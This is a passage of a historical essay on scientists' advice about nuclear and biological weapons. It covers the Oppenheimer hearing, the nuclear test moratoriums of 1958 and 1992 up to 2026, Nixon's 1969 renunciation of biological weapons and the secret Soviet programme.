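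Five people who had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949 testified for Oppenheimer, including Dean and the director of Los Alamos, and a sixth sent a letter in his favour. In June the AEC voted four to one to withdraw his clearance, with Smyth dissenting. The majority said that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb and based its decision on defects of character and on his associations with Communists. This explanation is doubtful, given how much of the hearing had dealt with his advice. His consulting contract was also about to expire, so the AEC could have ended his access to secrets by letting it lapse.

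The hearing's effect on later advisers is difficult to measure, because people who keep an opinion to themselves leave no record of it. Some had reason to be careful well before the hearing. In 1950 Strauss told the director of the FBI that the Fuchs case would make many physicists very careful about what they said in public. Conant lost an election for president of the National Academy of Sciences that year. The chemist Wendell Latimer later told the FBI that he had helped defeat Conant because he thought Conant was under Oppenheimer's influence. Rabi and Bethe, who had both opposed the bomb, still advised Eisenhower on a test ban after the hearing. Many colleagues shunned Teller for his testimony.

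In December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, because the AEC had followed a flawed process that broke the agency's own rules.

### Would waiting have been dangerous?

York tested the committee's advice by imagining that Truman had followed it and the Soviet Union had pursued the hydrogen bomb anyway. In both of his scenarios, the United States goes on improving its atomic bombs and starts a crash programme for the super only after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tests a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion. The scenarios differ in how soon the Soviet Union tests a true superbomb.

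| | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

York argues that the Soviet bomb of August 1953 would not have put the United States behind, because it was probably less powerful than a 500-kiloton atomic bomb that the Americans tested in November 1952. In his worst case, the two countries would have reached the superbomb within months of each other. Building a large number of weapons usually takes several years after a successful test, and the United States had the greater production capacity. York thinks the Soviets would more likely have been delayed without the American superbomb test of 1952, which showed that a much better design existed and produced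 fallout that may have held clues to how it worked.

The main reply is that Soviet scientists did not need an American example. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union decided to pursue thermonuclear weapons in the same months as Truman, or possibly earlier, and there is no evidence that it hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This makes York's "most probable" case less likely and weakens the majority's hope that other countries would follow an American example. It weakens York's claim about security less, because his worst case already assumes that the Soviet Union continues its work and succeeds on the date it actually did.

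York's argument is weaker on the American dates. He assumes that physicists starting in 1953 would have found a workable design about as quickly as they did after 1950, or faster, because they would have had better computers and more experience. But Bethe wrote in 1952 that Teller and Ulam's idea had come from a series of accidents, and that nobody could have predicted its timing. If Bethe was right, the United States might have trailed the Soviet Union by years. Teller thought that the idea followed naturally from earlier work, which would make York's dates more believable. Bethe was defending the pace of work at Los Alamos and Teller was complaining about it, so each had a stake in his answer. York also argues that the existing stockpile and the 500-kiloton bomb would have kept the United States safe even if the Soviet Union had built the superbomb first.

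York's argument also supports a different policy from the one the majority recommended. The majority said that nobody should ever produce the bomb, but in York's scenario the United States starts building it within four years, as soon as it sees evidence of Soviet progress. That is closer to Smyth's advice to wait and review the decision. York hoped the delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He gave this "much less than an even chance" of leading to an agreement, but thought an agreement would be valuable enough to justify a small risk.

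## Advisers and the pauses in nuclear testing

By the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev negotiated over a halt to nuclear testing, both their countries had tested hydrogen bombs. A halt would leave existing weapons in place and make new ones harder to develop. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years from 1958. The United States stopped again in 1992 and, as of early October 2026, had announced no nuclear explosion since.

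Much of the public pressure for a halt came from fear of fallout. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, predicted that continued atmospheric testing would cause more cancer deaths, and Teller answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more. Inside the American government, people argued more about which country gained most from testing than about fallout.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

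Until late 1957 Eisenhower heard about testing mainly from the AEC, which Strauss chaired, and from weapons scientists such as Teller and Lawrence. Truman had set up a scientific advisory committee in 1951, but several layers of bureaucracy separated it from him. According to LexisNexis, he seldom consulted it and it seldom volunteered advice.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. On 29 October Rabi, who then chaired the committee, met Eisenhower with Strauss present. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Rabi argued that the warhead for the coming Soviet missile probably had a weakness found in early American warheads, and that the Soviets would find the remedy if testing continued. Testing would improve American weapons, he said, but the Soviet Union would catch up. He also told Eisenhower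 that accepting Teller and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake.

In 1949 Rabi had called the hydrogen bomb evil, but now he based his argument on American advantage. Eisenhower replied that he had often said a country in the lead should agree to stop testing to freeze its advantage. Strauss objected that the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Eisenhower worried about explaining a sudden reversal to the allies, and asked the rival groups of scientists to try to resolve their differences.

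In November Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of the members listed in *President's Science Advisory Committee Members* (1958) worked for universities or companies, including Bethe at Cornell and James Fisk at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Their salaries did not depend on a testing programme, though several had helped build the first atomic bombs. According to Rigden (2007), the advisers had direct access to the president from 1957 until Eisenhower's term ended in January 1961.

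The committee's independence mattered in the spring of 1958, after Bethe led a government study of whether anyone could monitor a test halt. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists members of his panel from Livermore, Los Alamos, the Air Force, the CIA and the AEC, so the panel was not independent of the laboratories. It concluded that about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, backed by inspectors, could identify everything except some small underground tests. But the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* shows that the panel's members could not agree whether a halt would be a net military advantage.

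Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, say that Bethe's panel found the risks small and the political advantages large. That judgement seems to have come from the science committee, which discussed the panel's report in Puerto Rico in April. The committee told the government that a halt would preserve an American technical lead for several years, and that the country could not otherwise keep it.

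### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to let scientists study detection before diplomats discussed a treaty. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Fisk led the American delegation, which included only three junior observers from the State Department, while the Soviet delegation included a high-ranking diplomat. Richards and Zavales attribute this difference to a misunderstanding, since the Soviets thought a treaty would follow the technical talks and the Americans thought the talks would establish whether a treaty was possible.

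The experts agreed that instruments could readily detect tests in the air or the ocean. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because their only signal was a seismic wave, which could be mistaken for an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move downward at some of them. The experts could check this way of telling the two apart against only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in September 1957.

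The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British team, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. Inspectors would have to examine the other 10 per cent, which the Soviets put at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100.

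The experts did not settle who would order those inspections. Western delegates wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. How many unexplained tremors a country can tolerate is a political question that cannot be resolved by improving seismometers.

### How the first moratorium began and weakened

The Soviet Union had announced on 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, that it would stop testing if the others did. Eisenhower dismissed this as a "gimmick". In July, expecting to have to decide soon, he was inclined to tell the AEC to add any tests it really needed to the series then under way, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958).

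The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He would extend the pause year by year if inspections were working and other arms control was progressing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all tested intensively before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, then stopped too.

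In December Teller told Strauss that the scientists sent to Geneva had been wrong about how easily they could detect small underground tests (Strauss 1958, *Memorandum for the Files*). New data from American underground tests that October soon seemed to support him. They suggested that Penney's system would reliably identify events only above about 20 kilotons, instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the real number was close to zero.

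Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then described a way to cheat. If a country exploded a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would absorb less of the shock, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. A White House panel thought the factor was closer to ten. Bethe presented this idea, called decoupling, to the Soviet delegation in Geneva, and recalled that they "seemed stunned" because it implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 generally confirmed the effect, but the reduction was smaller than Latter's figure.

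The science committee doubted that more research would resolve the dispute. It told Eisenhower that some explosions would always be too small to distinguish from earthquakes, so the government would face "a purely political decision" about whether to accept the risk. Herter passed on the committee's presentation at Eisenhower's request in *Letter From Herter to McCone*. George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian in 1959, warned that technical monitoring was "showing some signs of getting out of hand", in the words of the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

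At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American promise expire. He said the United States was free to test but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

### Sakharov's appeal and the Soviet resumption

Khrushchev told a meeting of leading weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. According to his memoirs, Andrei Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note during the meeting, warning that new tests would favour the United States and endanger both the negotiations and world peace. Khrushchev replied in a long speech at dinner, saying that Sakharov was a good scientist but should leave politics to those who understood it. Nobody present supported Sakharov, and he went back to work on the largest bomb of the coming series.

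On 31 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin, and it exploded a bomb the next day. On 30 October it tested the largest device ever exploded, which American analysts then put at 58 megatons. A second panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The American laboratories had not been allowed to buy even cable, in case the purchase signalled an intention to test. They managed only a small underground explosion on 15 September.

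The moratorium held for about 34 months. Negotiators had spent most of that time on how to detect secret tests, but the Soviet Union ended the pause openly, which better seismometers would not have prevented. Bethe's report of March 1958 had cited an American intelligence estimate that the Soviets would probably denounce the moratorium and blame the West if they badly needed to test and ran a high risk of detection.

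### The partial ban of 1963

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and one banning all except underground tests. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States and the Soviet Union moved closer to agreeing on a complete ban. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev offered two or three, but neither compromised enough to close the gap. Even if they had agreed, the Senate probably would not have approved a comprehensive treaty.

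On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. It did not provide for inspections, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised a large programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere and better monitoring. Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman of the AEC, thought this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

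The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to restrain weapons design. Richards and Zavales count over 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. They also find that by the end of the 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but this was too late for the comprehensive treaty.

### The end of the committee

Nixon disbanded the science committee in 1973, according to the American Institute of Physics. He had drawn on its advice in 1969, when he gave up biological weapons. Officially, he disbanded it as part of a reorganisation that gave the science adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. Historians usually attribute the decision more to two public disputes.

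In 1969 Nixon asked Congress for a missile defence system called Safeguard. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and other former members of the President's Science Advisory Committee opposed it publicly, and it survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. A second dispute concerned a supersonic passenger aircraft. Richard Garwin, a sitting member of the committee, led a panel that advised the government in 1969 to withdraw its support for the aircraft, and the White House kept the panel's report confidential. Garwin then testified against the aircraft before Congress, using public information and speaking for himself. Congress ended the funding in 1971.

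Garwin thought he kept his right to speak as a citizen while advising the president. The White House could reasonably reply that a president will not confide in advisers who may campaign against him. Other quarrels, including Nixon's distrust of academics who opposed the Vietnam war, probably contributed to the abolition, so the testimony may not have been decisive.

But the committee served only the president, and its position depended entirely on him. Nixon could ignore its advice, keep its reports from Congress and close it down, and no law required him to replace it. Staying silent might have saved the committee, but Congress would then have voted on the aircraft without hearing from the person who had examined it most closely. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating a new White House science office.

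### The moratorium since 1992

In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests over the objections of President George H. W. Bush. The same law restricted later tests and banned them after September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, while diplomats negotiated a comprehensive test ban treaty. The Pentagon wanted the treaty to permit explosions of up to about 500 tons so the laboratories could keep checking their weapons.

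The Department of Energy asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on defence, to study the question. Sidney Drell chaired the study, and Garwin and veteran weapons designers also took part. In August 1995 they reported high confidence in the existing weapons. They found that tests of up to 500 tons would add to that confidence, but only if the laboratories kept repeating them, which a permanent ban could not allow. A week or so later Clinton endorsed a treaty that permitted no nuclear yield.

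The study gave Clinton a technical answer to the Pentagon, but he also relied on the laboratory directors' assurance that they could maintain the weapons without tests. In return he promised to fund a replacement for testing, much as Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs their safeguards. Eisenhower's outside advisers and laboratories had disagreed, but in 1995 the outside advisers and the laboratories gave the same answer, which made the advice easier to follow. JASON also had more than one client. When the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, took over as sponsor.

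The replacement, called stockpile stewardship, uses computer models, inspections of ageing warheads and subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the three laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command assess whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. They report their findings to the president through the secretaries of energy and defence, under a procedure Congress wrote into law in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes the NNSA's administrator as saying in 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to test. Some analysts fear that new warhead designs will create a technical reason to test.

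### The instruction of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025). The NNSA, not the Pentagon, would conduct such a test. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would be "non-critical explosions", which CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* interprets as subcritical experiments. But in an interview broadcast that day, Trump said he wanted to test the weapons "to see how they work", Exchange Monitor reported.

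Officials had not resolved the ambiguity by the following spring. In January 2026 the head of the NNSA said the decision was Trump's (Salem 2026, *NNSA's Williams*). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate on 24 March that there was no decision on what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full underground explosions. He accused Russia and China of secret tests and put the yield of the Chinese tests in the "hundreds of tons" (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). Both governments deny the accusation.

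The public evidence for the charge is weak. Another American official cited data recorded in Kazakhstan in June 2020 as a sign of a Chinese explosion. But the head of the international test-ban organisation said it had detected nothing that matched a nuclear test, according to the Slovenian news report *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov*. The organisation's network was designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

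On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated decoupling, the method Latter had described in 1959 (Trevithick, 2026).

The United States has gone eleven months without a nuclear explosion, but that does not prove that Trump has decided against one. According to Exchange Monitor, a full underground test takes 24 to 36 months to prepare, and a simple one takes six to ten months.

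### Why the second pause has lasted longer

| | 1958–1961 | Since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | No agreed inspections; doubts about underground tests of up to 20 kilotons | A global monitoring network; doubts about tests of a few hundred tons |
| Substitutes for testing | Few | Computer models, subcritical experiments and a yearly assessment |
| Legal backing | Public declarations; the American one expired after 14 months | An act of Congress with an exception; a treaty signed in 1996 but not in force |
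| Rivals' conduct | The Soviet Union prepared a large series and resumed; France began testing | Russia and China have announced no tests since 1990 and 1996; India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested |

Legal backing only partly explains why the pauses have lasted. The 1992 law no longer forbids an American test, because its exception came into effect when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The three countries still have obligations as signatories, but no court is likely to enforce them.

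Substitutes for testing probably matter more. In 1961 a laboratory that wanted to know whether a new design worked had to explode it. American laboratories now have the records of more than 1,000 tests and a well-funded program to maintain the weapons they tested. A general halt also preserves the lead of the country with the most data. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports interviews with experts who said that renewed American tests would let other countries catch up. Rabi told Eisenhower the same thing in 1957. The United States therefore gives up less by not testing than the length of its pause suggests.

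The pause does count as held, since US officials considered a test in 2020 and Trump demanded testing in 2025. That verdict is provisional while Washington disputes what Russia and China are doing underground. The Kremlin has said that Russia will test if the United States does, according to Fortune (2025), which is how a player in an assurance game would behave. This makes a mistaken accusation dangerous, because if the United States tested in response to a Chinese explosion that never happened, Russia could still begin its own series of tests.

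## Giving up biological weapons, and building them in secret

Seismometers can detect most nuclear tests from abroad, but biological weapons are much harder to detect because a laboratory that works on them can look like one that makes vaccines. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 after a six-month official review. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning them in 1972, not long after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme. Scientists influenced both the American decision to give up the weapons and the Soviet decision to expand work on them.

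### The wartime committees

American scientists had helped start the programme that President Nixon ended. In October 1941 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences to survey the field of biological warfare. The academy appointed a committee under the bacteriologist Edwin Fred, which submitted two reports in the first half of 1942. The committee called biological warfare feasible and recommended specific action, according to a 1944 history by George Merck, the head of a drug company. The University of Oxford quotes Merck's history in an online collection.

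Stimson sent the first report to the army's General Staff in March 1942 and wrote to President Roosevelt in April. In August the government put Merck in charge of a new War Research Service inside a civilian agency. The academy appointed a second committee in October at the service's request. Its name, "ABC", deliberately stood for nothing, according to the National Academies' guide to their archives. Merck wrote that the reports of Fred's committee had formed the basis for all later military and civilian planning.

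The programme continued after the war. Its stated aim at first was to deter a biological attack or retaliate after one. By the late 1960s, secret field trials had shown "the mass killing power" of the weapons, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### The review of 1969

Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the documents from that review. Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped two different programmes together. Treating them separately made it easier to give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

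Even so, the Pentagon was slow to contribute, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had to extend the deadline to October. Meanwhile, the United Nations was discussing Soviet proposals to ban both chemical and biological weapons. Charles Yost, the American representative, warned Kissinger that his delegation would struggle without a settled policy. He hoped the United States would at last ratify the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of both in war.

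The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive biological capability, but Laird and the State Department were willing to limit the programme to defensive research. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Nixon abolished four years later, recommended ending the offensive work and destroying the stocks.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had no formal role in the review, but he knew Kissinger from the university. He had already helped organise a scientists' petition to President Johnson on the subject. In September 1969 he privately circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists it among the key documents.

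The National Security Council met on 18 November and, according to the State Department, dealt mainly with chemical weapons, including tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. By then, giving up biological weapons was apparently the less contentious part of the review.

On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He also supported a draft convention that Britain had proposed that summer. Under his formal order, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, the United States renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept them for deterrence and retaliation.

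Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. These are poisons that living things produce, but they can't multiply or spread from person to person, so officials could class them either as chemical weapons, which Nixon had kept, or as biological weapons, which he had given up. *The New York Times* reported that the agencies disagreed, and members of Congress commented on the omission. In January 1970 Meselson circulated another paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, and on 14 February Nixon renounced toxin weapons too.

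Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, introduces him as the one man responsible for Nixon's decision on toxins. This probably overstates his influence. Keeping toxin weapons would have undermined the November announcement, and the agencies were already arguing about them before he wrote his paper. But one scientist's paper could matter more here than in the main decision, because the agencies disagreed over how to classify toxins, and Meselson understood the science better than most of the people deciding.

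### Why Nixon gave them up

The government's review concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". The country's nuclear weapons could already deter an attack, and it was keeping its chemical weapons.

Issues in Science and Technology adds another motive. American planners feared that hostile countries in the Third World would acquire biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. On this account, Nixon wanted to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth having, which was misleading because the field trials had shown otherwise. The two motives are compatible, because a weapon that adds little to a large nuclear arsenal could greatly strengthen a country that has none. The successful trials therefore gave the United States a reason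 to discourage the technology, whereas Soviet success with the atomic bomb in 1949 had given it a reason to build the hydrogen bomb.

The Vietnam War was also a factor in Nixon's decision. The United States was under heavy criticism for using herbicides there, and Nixon could answer some of it by giving up weapons his secretary of defense did not want.

The scientists were urging a step that the government already had reasons to take. In January 1950 President Truman had sided with the Joint Chiefs against his scientific advisers. In 1969 the secretary of defense sided with the scientists, which left the Joint Chiefs isolated. The advisers probably made the renunciation more complete, especially on toxins, but it is hard to believe that they could have obtained it from a president who valued the weapons.

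### The toxin in the CIA's vault

Nixon's order covered the whole government, but the CIA kept some of its toxin for five years. On 20 May 1975, CIA staff searching a small vault found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. William Colby, the agency's director, told the Senate's Church Committee about the toxin that September, and the committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) prints his testimony.

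Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, had stored lethal agents for the CIA. In 1970 the head of a CIA branch had the shellfish toxin moved from there to a CIA laboratory. When his superior then told him to have the army destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin. He later said the toxin had been so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense.

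Officials disagreed about what orders had been given. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and Thomas Karamessines, one of his deputies, recalled giving clear instructions to destroy the stockpile. But Nathan Gordon, the former branch chief, told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to find and destroy the toxin. He said the CIA had accepted a stockpile of five grams, less than half of what the searchers found. According to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*, the order should have reached Gordon through Sidney Gottlieb, the head of technical services, who warned that he might refuse to testify.

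Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the work at Fort Detrick, and few of them wrote anything down. The two who knew about the toxin both said they had told nobody, not even their immediate superior. The secret came out because Colby had repeatedly asked staff to report questionable past activities, and an officer not directly involved in the project came forward.

Senator Frank Church, who chaired the committee, said that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after both a presidential order and an international commitment. He was right about the order, but the convention had taken effect only two months before the search. The few grams in the storeroom were not a weapons programme, and the Senate held public hearings within four months of the discovery. But a middle-ranking official had been able to set aside a president's decision, and his superiors could not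 have noticed without looking in the vault.

### Ovchinnikov's proposal

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. By the late 1960s, some officials in its Ministry of Defence thought the programme was ineffective, and unnecessary because the country now had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests that Nixon's announcement may have strengthened their view. Leading Soviet biologists helped to defeat the officials' argument, which was much the same as the one that had just prevailed in Washington.

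The most influential scientist was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he wanted the state to pay for genetic engineering. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest body, and advised the commission that oversaw the arms industry. He seems to have told both that the Pentagon would probably use the new techniques to make weapons. Former weapons scientists credited him with saying that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine.

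Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov had put his case to the party's Central Committee in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik had not read it but had heard about it from friends at the academy, who told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on one about nuclear weapons that a physicist sent to Stalin in 1938. That date is almost certainly wrong, since chemists discovered fission only at the end of 1938. Flerov's letter of 1942 fits the description better.

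Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the army, because the Politburo left most military decisions to the General Staff. Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had directed the biological programme since 1954, wanted to save it from the sceptics. He could argue that the Americans had merely moved their programme into companies and universities. In 1970 an American army journal published a speculative article on future biological weapons. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant official approval, and Soviet officers may have assumed that the same was true in America.

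The biologists gained a great deal. A secret edict of 1971 made military biotechnology a high priority. Another edict supported biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry in 1974, the year American biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA. Five of the academy's institutes, including Ovchinnikov's own, took part in the work that followed. Several of his former colleagues thought he had little interest in weapons and wanted political influence and money to distribute to scientists he favoured.

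Most of this account comes from people who worked in the civilian part of the programme and had no access to high-level decisions. The official records are still secret, and Ovchinnikov died in 1988 without giving his own version, before any of them had spoken in public. But nearly all of them agree that he was important, and *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) also names a small group of senior academy scientists among those responsible for maintaining the programme. The biologists were probably responsible for its new methods and much of its growth, but not for its existence, since it was already forty years old and the generals had the final say.

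### A convention without inspectors

The edict of 1971 also created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a plausible cover. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, health and agriculture together ran 40 to 50 facilities, by Leitenberg's count. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme that any nation has undertaken.

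The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the final text, which neither banned research nor provided for inspections. Leitenberg says the British draft had done both, but Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, who studied Nixon's decision for the National Defense University, dispute that it provided for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

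Inspectors would have found it hard to tell defensive research from offensive. But the Soviet programme also had a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea and at least seven factories held in reserve for wartime production, which would have been harder to explain as defensive.

The Soviet government classified the programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons, because the convention was about to make it illegal. The KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans were doing the same. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial.

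American agencies had given Moscow some reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the scheme only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls it "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect their government's decision. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

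An accident in 1979 came close to exposing the programme. Anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not inspect the site. Meselson, who had helped end the American programme, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He could take a team to Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the team traced the outbreak to the laboratory.

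### The defectors

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Pasechnik, who had directed one of its main research institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. In March 1990 the United States and Britain formally asked the Soviet government to shut down the programme. Their leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about it, and that his colleagues had been discussing a plan since 1986 to destroy the stocks and keep everything else. Leitenberg also notes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, and that these were the weakest months of his rule.

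Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. But he kept the officers who ran it, and more defectors reported that work was continuing. That September Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out talks on the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programmes opened Biopreparat's sites, where visitors found legitimate civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and under Vladimir Putin the Russian government had gone back to claiming that all the Soviet research was defensive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or when the offensive work stopped.

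### Why only one promise held

The American renunciation counts as having held, apart from the CIA's toxin. It was tested most after 1989, when Washington learned that the Soviet Union had been building biological weapons all along. The United States asked Moscow to stop and did not revive its own programme. It had given up the weapons before there was a treaty, for reasons that did not depend on what the Soviet Union did, so those reasons still applied after it learned of the Soviet cheating.

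The Soviet promise fits none of the outcomes in the first section, because there was never any restraint to end. Soviet leaders signed the convention while the programme was growing and did not reduce it when the convention took effect.

The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, so nuclear deterrence alone cannot explain the difference. But the Soviet General Staff believed that the United States was ahead, and it worried about a war with China, whose soldiers could greatly outnumber Soviet troops along a very long border. Brezhnev left such judgements to his generals, while Nixon overruled his. The scientists' interests also differed. Most of the American advisers in 1969 had university careers that did not depend on biological weapons, but Soviet biologists could get money for their field by promising weapons. Fred's committee had recommended a programme in 1942, when the United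 States was at war, so nationality and character had little to do with the difference.

Whether inspections would have prevented the Soviet violation depends on why Soviet leaders cheated. If they believed the Americans were cheating too, they may have been in an assurance game, and enough access to American laboratories could have changed their minds. But Zilinskas thinks they also wanted weapons that no rival knew about or could defend against. That aim would have put them in a prisoner's dilemma, where only a serious risk of being caught and punished could have deterred them. The first defector arrived seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, and Western governments responded by complaining through diplomatic channels.

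## The pause in recombinant DNA research and its successors

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technology that Soviet biologists were secretly adapting for weapons. Biologists complied until a conference the following February, where participants agreed on safety rules. The technique already worked, and some of the signers had invented it, whereas the American advisers of 1949 had opposed a bomb that nobody yet knew how to build.

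### From a private worry to a public letter

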